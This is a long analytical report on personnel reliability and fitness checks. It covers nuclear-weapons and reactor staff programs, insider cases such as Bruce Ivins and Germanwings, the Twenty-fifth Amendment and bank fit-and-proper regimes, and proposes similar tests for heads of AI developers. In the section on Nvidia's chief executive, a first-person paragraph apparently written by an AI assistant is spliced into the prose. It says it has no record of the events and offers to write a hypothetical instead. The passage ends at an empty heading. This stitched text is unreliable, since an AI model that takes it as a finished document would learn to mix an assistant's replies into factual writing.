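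Decertification goes on an officer's permanent record, so she may see it as a punishment, although officially it is not one and she can still do other work.

### Civilian programs and random drug tests

The Department of Energy, which makes and maintains the weapons, runs a similar scheme, the *Human Reliability Program* (HRP), for people with access to nuclear explosives and certain materials and facilities. They must recertify at least every 12 months, under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes separate reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, a manager and a security specialist, with a written psychological test every third year. Several people therefore review each case, whereas the military relies more heavily on one commander.

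The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets fitness-for-duty rules for civilian nuclear power plants. The rules apply mainly to people who can enter a plant's protected areas without an escort.

| | Military program | Energy Department program | Civilian reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Unit commander | Energy Department official | Plant operator |
| Health checks | Review of medical records, with an examination if they are inadequate | Yearly medical assessment | Assessment when a test or someone's behaviour raises concern |
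| Drug tests | Every calendar year for certified Air Force personnel | At least yearly, at random | Random, with yearly tests equal to 50% of the people covered |

The reactor rules also normally limit operators and certain other staff to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. A supervisor can enforce these limits without asking staff how tired they feel.

Random tests leave many people untested in a given year, because the same person can come up twice. If each draw is independent and the yearly testing rate is *r*, the chance that someone faces at least one test is about

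1 − e^(−*r*)

At a random testing rate of 50%, an employee has a 39% chance of being tested at least once in a year. The NRC has proposed cutting the rate to 25% for plant employees outside critical safety and security jobs, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*. Their chance of being tested would fall to 22%. For someone who takes a drug every week and has detectable traces on three days out of seven, the yearly chance of a positive test would fall from about 19% to 10%.

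In the NRC's figures for the 2010s, fewer than 1% of random tests were positive. People applying for access failed more often, roughly 1% of the time. These figures don't show how many workers use drugs, because some avoid a test and others cheat. By the late 2010s, attempts to cheat, such as bringing in someone else's urine, made up at least a fifth of recorded violations.

### What the number of removals can show

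The military program once covered far more people than it does now. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the Pentagon's figures from 1975 to 1990. At the end of 2016, the program covered 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A separate Air Force program with similar standards covered another 36,464 security personnel.

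| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, commanders decertified about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, mental or behavioural traits for 20%, and alcohol for 11%. Most of the remaining removals involved crime, negligence or a poor attitude. Abrams thinks the removal rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981, which discouraged drug use.

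A low removal rate could mean that few people were unfit or that commanders missed most of those who were. If commanders removed no fit people by mistake, a rate of 2.9% could mean that 3% were unfit and commanders caught nearly all of them, or that 10% were unfit and commanders caught fewer than three in ten. Abrams concluded from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. But the 1990 figure counts people whom commanders removed during the year, including some removed for negligence or a bad attitude, and leaves out unfit people whom commanders missed.

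These numbers also aren't enough to calculate how many accidents the program prevented. That depends on what the people removed would have done if they had stayed, and on whether other safeguards would have stopped them. Nobody ran a comparison group of nuclear bases without a reliability program, because it would have been too risky. If each of the 1,900 had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident that year, removing that many people every year would prevent about one accident every five years. If the chance was one in ten million, it would prevent about one every 5,000 years.

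Fewer than 5% of removals from the Energy Department's earlier Personnel Security Assurance Program in a typical year were related to reliability, according to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001). Most removals were administrative, such as when someone changed jobs.

The program at least takes little time to run. In 2012 it took Air Force bases nearly 38,000 hours to manage more than 12,000 people, or about three hours each.

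### Colleagues who knew and kept quiet

The cases of two certified servicemen from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State show how continuous evaluation can fail. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old marine, shot himself while guarding nuclear weapons. He had talked for weeks about suicide and had claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, killed three people and then himself.

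Drizpaul's colleagues knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised gun and talked about having no problem killing people. None of this had reached his supervisors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). Jelly's colleagues had said nothing because he was always "joking around". A Pentagon official told the auditors that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers. The rules did not yet require peers to report them, but the Pentagon was adding that requirement.

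The reliability program did not end officers' habit of staying silent about colleagues' misconduct. In January 2014, Air Force investigators looking into illegal drug possession, in an inquiry involving 11 officers at six bases, found exam answers on missile officers' phones. Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to monthly tests. At one point the Air Force had taken 92 officers off duty, about half of the base's launch crews, because they had cheated or had known about the cheating and told no one.

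The pass mark was 90%, but the Air Force's investigation found that commanders had pressured officers to score 100% and used the results to decide promotions. In March 2014 the Air Force fired nine commanders, let a colonel resign and said it would discipline dozens of junior officers (Associated Press, 2014). The nine had not cheated, but the Air Force held them responsible for failing to notice the cheating.

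The Pentagon also ordered an independent review, whose members visited all of the Navy's and Air Force's nuclear forces in the United States (Department of Defense, 2014). This review and an internal one found that the reliability programs had become too complicated. According to GAO, frequent inspections had led units to spend their effort on preparing for inspectors instead of checking whether people were reliable. Many senior leaders didn't know about problems their own units had written down. Inspectors now spend less time auditing files and more time asking staff what they would do in a given situation.

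A drug test, like a tidy file, can create false confidence. The military dropped LSD from its standard drug test in 2006. In 2016 investigators discovered that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles in Wyoming had been taking it off duty. The Associated Press later reported that a careless social media post had exposed them.

Outsiders may also be the first to notice a problem with a senior officer. In 2013 staff at a casino in Iowa caught Vice Admiral Tim Giardina, the deputy commander of US nuclear forces, using counterfeit poker chips. He said he had found the chips and denied making them. The chain of command worked once the casino had caught him. His superiors suspended him from nuclear work, and he lost the post that October.

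### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent them, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

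Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the Army failed to check his fitness. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and found that his long psychiatric history should have kept him from working with anthrax. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. He had also reported some of his symptoms on Army medical forms and signed releases that would have let the Army obtain his psychiatric records, but nobody followed up.

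The Army's laboratory adopted its stricter reliability program only after the attacks, but it already had enough information before them to justify asking more questions. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns organisations not to assume they will read red flags properly. Ivins was a respected scientist with valuable skills, which would have given his colleagues more reason to explain his behaviour away. Colleagues of a brilliant founder may explain away the founder's behaviour for the same reason.

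### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Lubitz had suffered severe depression during his training in 2008 and 2009. German aviation doctors later let him fly on the condition that his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. From late 2014 he saw several private doctors about his eyesight, sleep and mental health. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors had also given him sick notes, which he did not pass on to the airline.

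France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2016 that Lubitz had probably kept quiet about his condition partly because he feared losing the right to fly. He still owed money for his training, and his insurance would not have replaced his income for long. The doctors who knew about his condition had to weigh a possible danger to the public against strict confidentiality rules, and German law did not clearly define when they could speak.

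More frequent medical examinations might not have helped. His aviation doctors examined him every year but had to rely heavily on what he told them.

### Why people hide an illness, and treatment for pilots

People have reason to conceal an illness when admitting it would cost them their work. Suppose being caught would cost a pilot an amount *L*, voluntarily reporting the problem would cost *R*, and the chance of being caught is *q*. Looking only at her career, she should report it if

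*R* < *qL*

If reporting ends the pilot's career just as surely as being caught, *R* equals *L*, and she does better to hide the problem unless detection is certain. If she could get treatment and return to work, reporting might do her only a fifth as much harm as being caught, and she would do better to report whenever the chance of detection was above 20%. Letting pilots return after treatment can therefore improve reporting without a better medical test, although a pilot in a crisis may not calculate like this.

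Surveys suggest that many pilots hide health problems. William Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that 56% of 3,765 American pilots had avoided health care or changed how they sought it because they feared losing their medical certificates. The pilots chose to respond, so the figure may not be accurate for the whole profession, but the true share is unlikely to be tiny.

The best-known attempt to make reporting less risky began in 1974 as a project of the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union. It grew into the HIMS program (Human Intervention Motivation Study), which treats pilots for addiction and helps them return to work. A pilot usually starts with several weeks of residential treatment. Specially trained doctors then assess whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should let him fly again. After he returns, he faces random tests, regular medical reviews,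 and monitoring by a manager and another pilot, often for years. He can hope to fly again without first convincing everyone that he is cured, as long as he accepts this supervision.

The program has returned several thousand pilots to the cockpit, and its supporters report long-term success rates of about 85% to 90%. But in 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine said it could not evaluate the program's effectiveness because it had not obtained the necessary data. Even if the rates are accurate, pilots have unusually strong reasons to stay sober and may do better than most people in any treatment program.

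Doctors provide a better-documented comparison. Thomas McLellan and colleagues followed 904 American physicians who entered state addiction programs with long-term monitoring. In their 2008 study, about 79% of those they could assess were licensed and working five years later. This shows that many people with a serious addiction can eventually return to demanding work. The study didn't include similar doctors who went without monitoring, so it can't show how much the programs contributed to these outcomes.

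Aviation authorities have also relaxed some rules on mental illness. In 2010 the FAA began allowing pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants, subject to conditions, and offered leniency to those who had been taking them secretly. After the Germanwings crash, the European Union required airlines to give pilots access to a support program, in which they can usually talk first to a trained colleague.

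Such programs would be harder to extend to a founder. A pilot who takes six months off can return to flying a similar aircraft, but a chief executive may find that his deputy has replaced him. He would have more reason to seek help early if the board guaranteed his pay and a fair review of whether he could return.

### Nobody certifies the president

The Air Force's vice chief of staff certifies the generals who run its major commands if their posts require certification. But officials above the level of a wing, a unit led by a colonel or a brigadier general, can certify others without being certified themselves unless their own posts fall under the program. The president has no certifying official, needs no security clearance, and is not legally required to have a medical examination.

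A president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Officers check that the order came from the president and that it is valid, but no one is assigned to check the president's state of mind. Commanders can refuse an illegal order. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told senators that he would have refused to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. When they asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. An impaired president might also give a disastrous order that was lawful, which commanders could not refuse on those grounds.

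In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. Hering said he had a right to know about the safeguards, and the Air Force replied that his duties did not require him to know. A board recommended discharging him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he lost his appeals. Under the reliability program, the Air Force would have expected him to report a fellow launch officer who seemed unstable, but the program had no channel for reporting the same concern about the president.

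Senior officials faced a version of his question a year later. As Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed in August 1974, some of his aides worried about his drinking and his state of mind. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. No one has found a written instruction, and accounts differ about what he said. If the reports are accurate, Schlesinger took a sensible precaution by claiming a power that the law did not clearly give him. The precaution would have worked only if officers had obeyed him instead of the president.

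In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed launch procedures with senior officers after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called him with concerns about Donald Trump. Milley later told senators that he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the president" and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command. One fear reported at the time was that Trump might attack China, which Trump said he had never even thought of doing.

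### The Twenty-fifth Amendment

The Constitution does provide a formal way to suspend a president. Under section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, the vice-president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job. Congress can name another body to act in place of the department heads, but never has.

If the vice-president and eight department heads sign, the vice-president immediately becomes acting president. The president can reply in writing that he is able to serve. The vice-president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to disagree, and the vice-president stays in charge in the meantime. If they disagree, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session. Keeping the president out of power takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If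 every member voted, 146 representatives or 34 senators could restore him.

This is harder than impeachment, which requires only a simple majority in the House before the two-thirds vote in the Senate. The drafters wanted to protect a president who was merely unpopular. They also saw that the country couldn't wait three weeks to find out who was in charge, so they had power transferred first and the dispute settled afterwards. Under Sumner Redstone's trust, by contrast, his successors could take control only after someone had established that he lacked capacity.

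No vice-president and cabinet have ever used section 4 of the 25th Amendment. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, White House staff had the papers ready, but nobody signed them. In 1987 an aide suggested that Reagan's new chief of staff, Howard Baker, consider using the amendment because staff had described the president as inattentive. Baker and his colleagues watched Reagan closely at a meeting, decided he was fine and dropped the idea. In January 2021 the House voted 223 to 205 to urge Vice-President Mike Pence to use it against Trump. Pence refused, writing that the amendment was not a means of punishment.

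Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment has never been used, but it may still have helped by encouraging staff to look more carefully at the president's condition. The people who must start the process have strong reasons not to. The president chose the department heads and can dismiss them if he learns what they are planning, and the vice-president would appear to be seizing the job. None of them needs medical training, and the amendment doesn't define inability or require an examination.

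A board judging a chief executive's fitness has similar problems with loyalty but fewer legal hurdles. OpenAI's directors did not need a two-thirds vote to dismiss Sam Altman, although he soon returned as chief executive.

### A program for an AI developer

No AI developer is publicly known to have a reliability program that covers its chief executive. RAND's proposals for vetting insiders were mainly about theft, but a developer could adapt the military program to cover decisions about training and release as well.

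A personnel reliability program for frontier AI would start by classifying posts as critical or controlled. A post would be critical if its holder, alone or with one other person, could start or continue a dangerous training run, approve a release, copy the weights or switch off a safeguard. Controlled posts would give access to the equipment but not the ability to change a model.

| Post | Category | Who would certify the holder |
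|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, and any deputy who can approve releases | Critical | An independent panel |
| Heads of research, safety and security | Critical | The chief executive, with the panel's approval for any removal |
| Engineers who can copy weights or disable safeguards | Critical | Their division head |
| Technicians and guards at data centres | Controlled | The site manager |

If the list had 200 people and the work took about as long as it did on Air Force bases, the company would spend roughly 640 hours a year on it. The panel would cost more, but still very little compared with training a frontier model.

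The chief executive must not appoint or dismiss the panel. At OpenAI, the Foundation could choose it on the advice of Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the board of the business. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint it. Three members would be better than one because no single person could suspend a chief executive out of spite or protect one out of friendship. One member should be a doctor, and another should understand how the company decides on releases.

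Staff would report concerns about the chief executive directly to the panel. The panel would first look at conduct, such as unread safety reports, unexplained reversals or several nights without sleep before an approval. It would ask for a medical examination only if it had objective evidence that a health problem was affecting the chief executive's work. This requirement would satisfy American law and limit false alarms. The doctor would tell the other members what the chief executive could safely do, but not the diagnosis.

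Suppose a chief executive has barely slept for two weeks and insists on releasing a model although he can't explain the results of its safety tests. The head of safety contacts the panel that morning. By evening, two members agree there is enough doubt to suspend his authority over releases for 14 days. He keeps his pay, title and other duties, and a deputy the board has already approved takes over the decision. The panel can extend the suspension to 90 days if it gives written reasons. After that, the board must restore his authority or decide what else to do.

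Written reasons matter even for decisions in the executive's favour. When GAO examined 54 personnel records at one nuclear site in the early 1990s, it found six people with past drug use whom officials had certified without recording why. Without such a record, a later panel would struggle to tell whether an earlier one had considered a warning or missed it.

The program also needs protection against misuse. A rival could report a healthy chief executive to delay a release, so the panel should be able to dismiss a weak complaint within hours. A chief executive could also call a safety researcher unstable after she objected to a launch. Congress addressed a similar risk in the military in the early 1990s, when it restricted commanders' power to send whistleblowers for psychiatric evaluations as a reprisal. At an AI developer, the panel would have to approve the removal of any critic from a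 certified post, and it could not treat disagreement about safety as a symptom.

A company could adopt all this voluntarily, but a founder with enough votes could abolish it. At SpaceX, Elon Musk could replace the directors who enforced the panel's decision. A condition in a licence, a large customer's contract or an insurance policy would be harder for him to cancel alone. But the regulator, customer or insurer would have to be willing to withdraw the licence, contract or cover if he ignored a suspension.

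## Fit-and-proper tests for bank executives

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's check of the honesty, competence and soundness of a person who wants to run a bank or similar firm. British and euro-area regulators use versions of this test to decide whether someone may run a large bank, and American regulators use one to decide whether to ban a banker from the whole industry. A banker can't abolish the regulator that licenses his bank the way a founder can abolish a safety panel his own company created. The test is the closest existing model for licensing the heads of private AI companies.

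### How Britain approves senior bankers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individual executives responsible for their banks' failures in the financial crisis. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

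A bank must write down what each senior manager is responsible for. If its computers fail, the regulator can look up whose job it was to prevent that. The bank also checks each candidate's references and criminal record before it applies for approval, and the candidate normally can't start until the regulator approves. The PRA's median case took 36 days in the year to February 2026, according to regalert.today's *PRA Authorisations Performance Report 2025/26 Q4* (2026). After a sudden departure, a bank can appoint a temporary replacement without approval. Under changes the FCA (2026) announced, it then has 12 weeks to apply.

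Less senior staff who could still do serious harm, such as traders, don't need the regulator's approval, but their employer must certify every year that they are fit and proper. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms and trade bodies told the government the certificate had become a formality, and that large firms described making thousands of assessments for little benefit.

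If a bank breaks the rules, the regulator can also personally fine the senior manager in charge of that activity, but it must prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB was supervising a key supplier properly. A regulator could apply a similar test to an AI executive who accepted a contractor's word that a model was safe.

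The government plans to loosen the regime by removing yearly certification from legislation and letting regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them in advance. A minority of those consulted warned HM Treasury that firms might then appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their parent companies. In May 2026, ministers introduced a bill to make these changes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

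### The European and American versions

The European Central Bank vets the directors of the euro area's largest banks, including their chief executives. It considers their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. European law generally limits a director of a major bank to one executive post and two non-executive ones across all companies. Elon Musk would exceed that limit because he runs both Tesla and SpaceX.

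The European Central Bank can also approve someone on conditions, such as taking a course in risk management or giving up another job. British regulators have a similar power but rarely use it. HM Treasury explains that imposing a condition requires formal warning and decision notices, which can stigmatise the candidate, and gives the parties a right to go to a tribunal. It plans to let firms request conditional approval, which would avoid the notices.

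American regulators concentrate on removing bad bankers. A healthy, established bank can usually appoint a chief executive without asking anyone, although a troubled bank must notify its regulator, which can object. Under a section of federal banking law, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), the regulator can remove a banker and ban him from the industry if it proves three things:

- **Misconduct:** he broke a law or a regulator's order, engaged in an unsafe practice, or breached his duty to the bank.
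- **Effect:** the bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or he gained from what he did.
- **Culpability:** he was personally dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The banker can demand a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal to a federal court. In urgent cases the regulator can suspend him before the hearing, and he has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

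Regulators often impose a permanent ban long after a chief executive has left. John Stumpf resigned as head of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Regulators banned him in January 2020, when he also agreed to pay $17.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

### Why regulators refuse almost nobody

The PRA has published figures for several periods, and they contain no refusals at all.

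| Period | Senior manager applications | Refused | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to March 2021 | 6,323 | 0 | 471 to 480 |
| 2024/25 | 1,120 | 0 | 60 |
| 2025/26 | 1,250 | 0 | 31 |

Banks accounted for 627 of the 2025/26 cases and 17 of the withdrawals, and insurers for the rest. The latest two rows come from the PRA's *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026). The first comes from the Bank of England (2021), which said the PRA had the power to refuse but had "never been put in a position where it has had to do so".

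The FCA's approval rate is slightly lower. In 2024/25, it approved 6,252 of 6,780 senior manager applications (92%), and firms withdrew most of the others, according to the FCA's *Theme 1*.

These numbers could mean that the test is too easy. Banks may also reject weak candidates before applying, or withdraw an application after a regulator privately expresses doubts, to spare the candidate a formal refusal. We can't tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributes. The FCA's *Information on rejection, withdrawal and refusal rate (RWRR) for applications received* (2024) counts applications that firms withdrew after scrutiny together with those they withdrew for unrelated reasons, such as a candidate taking another job.

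Suppose 50 of the PRA's 1,250 candidates in 2025/26 (4%) were unfit. If all 31 candidates who withdrew were unfit people whom the PRA had warned off, it stopped 62% of the unfit candidates. If only five were, it stopped 10%. The PRA would publish the same figures in both cases. Researchers could learn more by following approved managers for several years and counting how many later committed serious misconduct.

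Regulators act more visibly against people already working in finance. The FCA banned 30 people in 2024/25 and 21 in 2025/26, but probably few of them were running a large bank. Many bans follow a criminal conviction or court judgment, according to GRIP, a compliance news service, so a court had already found misconduct. The FCA can restrict a senior manager's approval without the manager's agreement, but it did not use that power in either year. The FCA is also slow. Of the 26 non-criminal regulatory operations it closed in 2025/26, 11 had been open for more than five years.

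Private warnings work at banks partly because a bank can nominate someone else. A founder who already controls an AI developer would have little reason to withdraw his own name, so the regulator would have to reject him publicly or approve him.

### Paul Flowers and the limits of approval

In 2010 the Co-operative Bank chose Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as its chair. Members of Parliament later heard that he had done well in psychometric tests. The Financial Services Authority, then the banking regulator, interviewed him and accepted the appointment, relying on deputies with financial experience to make up for his lack of it.

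Flowers left in June 2013, as the bank revealed it needed £1.5 billion of extra capital. That November a parliamentary committee asked him how large the bank's total assets were. He answered £3 billion, but the correct figure was about £47 billion. Days later a newspaper published footage that appeared to show him buying illegal drugs. He apologised, saying he had done "stupid and wrong" things during a year of bereavement and pressure at work. In 2014 he pleaded guilty to possessing cocaine, crystal meth and ketamine.

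The FCA banned him in March 2018, nearly five years after he had left. It found that he had used a work phone to call premium-rate chat lines, and a work email account to send sexual messages and discuss illegal drugs.

The regulator's clearest mistake was in the initial interview, where a few questions about the bank's accounts would probably have exposed the gap in his knowledge. Deputies can't easily make up for a chair who doesn't recognise their mistakes. The interview was much less likely to uncover his drug use. The eventual ban also had little to do with how he had run the bank. Misuse of a phone was easier to attribute to one person than the capital shortfall, much of which an independent review traced to loans the bank had acquired in a merger before he became chair.

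### Jes Staley and the slowness of later action

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015, with the regulators' approval. The following year he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 for this. They concluded that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but let him stay in the job. According to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, the fine was the only enforcement action in the regime's first seven years.

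Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted of sex offences, had been a client of Staley's at his previous bank, JPMorgan. After American prosecutors charged Epstein with sex trafficking in 2019, the FCA asked Barclays about his relationship with Staley. Barclays replied that October, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men had not been close and that their last contact came well before Staley joined the bank. JPMorgan then gave the FCA emails in which Staley had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends. The two men had also been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

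The FCA began investigating within weeks, but Barclays' board said it had full confidence in Staley, and he ran the bank for almost two more years. He left in November 2021 after seeing the regulators' preliminary conclusions. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior financial posts and fine him £1.8 million. Staley argued that the letter was accurate in context, and he has said he knew nothing of Epstein's crimes. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

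In 2015, the regulators could not judge Staley's friendship with Epstein because they did not have the emails. Once they had them, they could prove that the letter was misleading, but the ban took more than five years to become final. The investigation did more than the ban to remove him, because its early findings led to his departure. Even so, he stayed on for two years, long enough for an AI developer to train and release several generations of models.

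### What AI laws require of leaders

The main AI laws regulate models and companies, and none of them makes the head of a developer pass a fitness test.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to assigning responsibility for managing those risks at each level, including the board. This resembles the first step of the British regime, but no regulator approves the people given these responsibilities. The Act also requires employers that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no such standard for a chief executive who releases a frontier model.

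California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their internal governance and report serious incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers. A company could comply with the law even if no bank regulator would approve its chief executive.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. It also creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines the character and fitness of people who want to run financial firms. The office's colleagues therefore know how to run such a test, but the Act gives the office no power to apply one to AI executives.

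Federal proposals have also tended to focus on models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025 and still before Congress in 2026, would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release, but it includes no test for the people who decide to release them.

### Scott Bessent's remark about Nvidia

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank with the same record on export rules, "a lot of the executives would be removed" (Ma 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*). He said the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, would already be inside the company.

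Bessent was discussing Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia's chips to China despite American restrictions. Nvidia had said in 2025 that it had investigated and found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Bessent said he still wanted to know whether any failures had begun with junior staff or at the top.

Before permanently removing any executives, bank regulators would have had to prove misconduct, effect and culpability separately for each one. A poor "culture of compliance" would not have been enough. Regulators might have been able to suspend executives sooner, but the executives could have gone to court within days to challenge the suspension.

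The interview also illustrates how an official could misuse a fitness test. The interviewer asked why the government had not blacklisted Megaspeed, and Ma reports that Bessent turned from the Commerce Department's role to Nvidia's conduct. His criticism may have been fair, but talking about unfit executives helped him avoid a question about the government. If Nvidia were a bank, federal law would stop Bessent from intervening in the Comptroller's enforcement cases, even though the Comptroller's office is part of the Treasury. An AI regulator would need similar protection.

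### Applying the test to AI developers

A regulator could test an AI executive's competence without expecting her to do research. It could give her the safety report on a model her company released last year and ask which tests the model failed, what the company did about them, and what result would have stopped the release. An executive who couldn't answer would be in roughly the position Flowers was in before Parliament. These questions would be a reasonable minimum, but they would not detect someone who understands the report and later ignores it.

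Suitable judges would be harder to find. Bank supervisors have experience of assessing executives but may know little about AI, while many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or hope to. A panel could include both kinds of expert and bar its members from joining a developer for several years. It should leave contested decisions to people who did not investigate the case. The PRA does this through a separate committee, according to the Bank of England's *Enforcement Decision Making Committee Report 2025/26* (2026).

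Officials could use licensing, like security vetting, to pressure a chief executive. An official might privately warn her board that the regulator was unlikely to renew her approval, and the board might replace her before there was a formal decision she could appeal. A law could reduce this risk by approving an application automatically if the regulator missed a deadline, and by requiring the regulator to record every private warning for a court or legislative committee to inspect.

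Licensing could also protect established companies. If the regulator demanded experience of running a frontier developer, only a few people would qualify, and most of them already run one. A heavily licensed industry can have very few newcomers. The PRA authorised one new deposit-taking firm in 2025/26, while 22 left the market, though capital rules and the economics of banking probably explain much more of that than tests of executives do. An AI law could accept other evidence of competence, apply only to companies that train frontier models, and test current leaders on the same terms as new ones.

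Supporters of such a law could reply that narrow grounds and court review already limit abuse in banking. American regulators can't ban a banker for his opinions, and the tribunal in Staley's case was independent enough to cut the fine. This is a good answer to fears of open persecution, but not of private pressure. Court review also takes time, so an AI regulator would need something like the immediate suspension in American banking law. The suspension could cover only the executive's authority over releases, as in a developer's own reliability program.

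Narrow grounds can miss a sincere leader with terrible judgement, who may have broken no law and told no lies. The phrase "continuing disregard" for safety might cover some of these leaders. A regulator could use it against a chief executive who had approved four releases without reading the test results, whatever his motives, but would struggle to use it against one who read everything and kept reaching strange conclusions.

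American banking law addresses founder control. Someone banned under section 1818(e) may not vote for a bank's directors without the regulators' permission, so he can't use his shares to install a board that will do what he wants. If Congress applied the same rule to AI developers, a ban on Musk would stop him from voting his SpaceX shares in board elections. The other shareholders could then elect a board that did not depend on him.

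## The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, and it has invested in many of its own customers, as Huamani and Madhani explain in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't decide when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, but whoever runs Nvidia can influence which developers grow quickly and, within the limits of export law, how many advanced chips reach China.

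Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds under 4% of the votes, so his board already has the independence that a banking-style voting ban would give SpaceX's directors. In November 2026 the board accepted his resignation over his personal conduct and refused to take him back, but it reinstated him six days after that refusal.

### From a newspaper report to a resignation

On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence had linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud-computing company Megaspeed. Some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. China dismissed the allegations, and no public evidence has established that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, according to *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026).

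The Justice Department was already criminally investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export rules. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy. Intelligence agencies had reportedly determined that she was in contact with China's top spy agency. The two positions are compatible because contact alone does not prove that she worked for the agency, and prosecutors need stronger evidence than intelligence officers do.

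On Sunday 8 November, Huang told staff in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and apologised to staff and his family. The board opened an investigation the same day, led by a committee of independent directors. In a statement published by Nvidia, the directors said they had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to carry out the inquiry.

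The directors' expression of confidence was a mistake, even if they meant it. They had just opened an inquiry into whether a foreign state had targeted their chief executive, and they gave staff and investors a provisional answer before anyone had investigated. They could have announced only the inquiry.

I have no record of Nvidia's chief executive resigning in November 2026, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If it happened after my training data ends, I can write it from news reports or company statements you share. I could also write it as a hypothetical case study with an invented company and executive.

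The board cited his conduct, which was much easier to judge than capture. A company can establish whether its chief executive had a relationship with a subordinate by asking the two people involved. Investigators might need months and access to secret material to find out what a foreign intelligence service wanted from him and whether it got anything.

### Eleven days under Colette Kress

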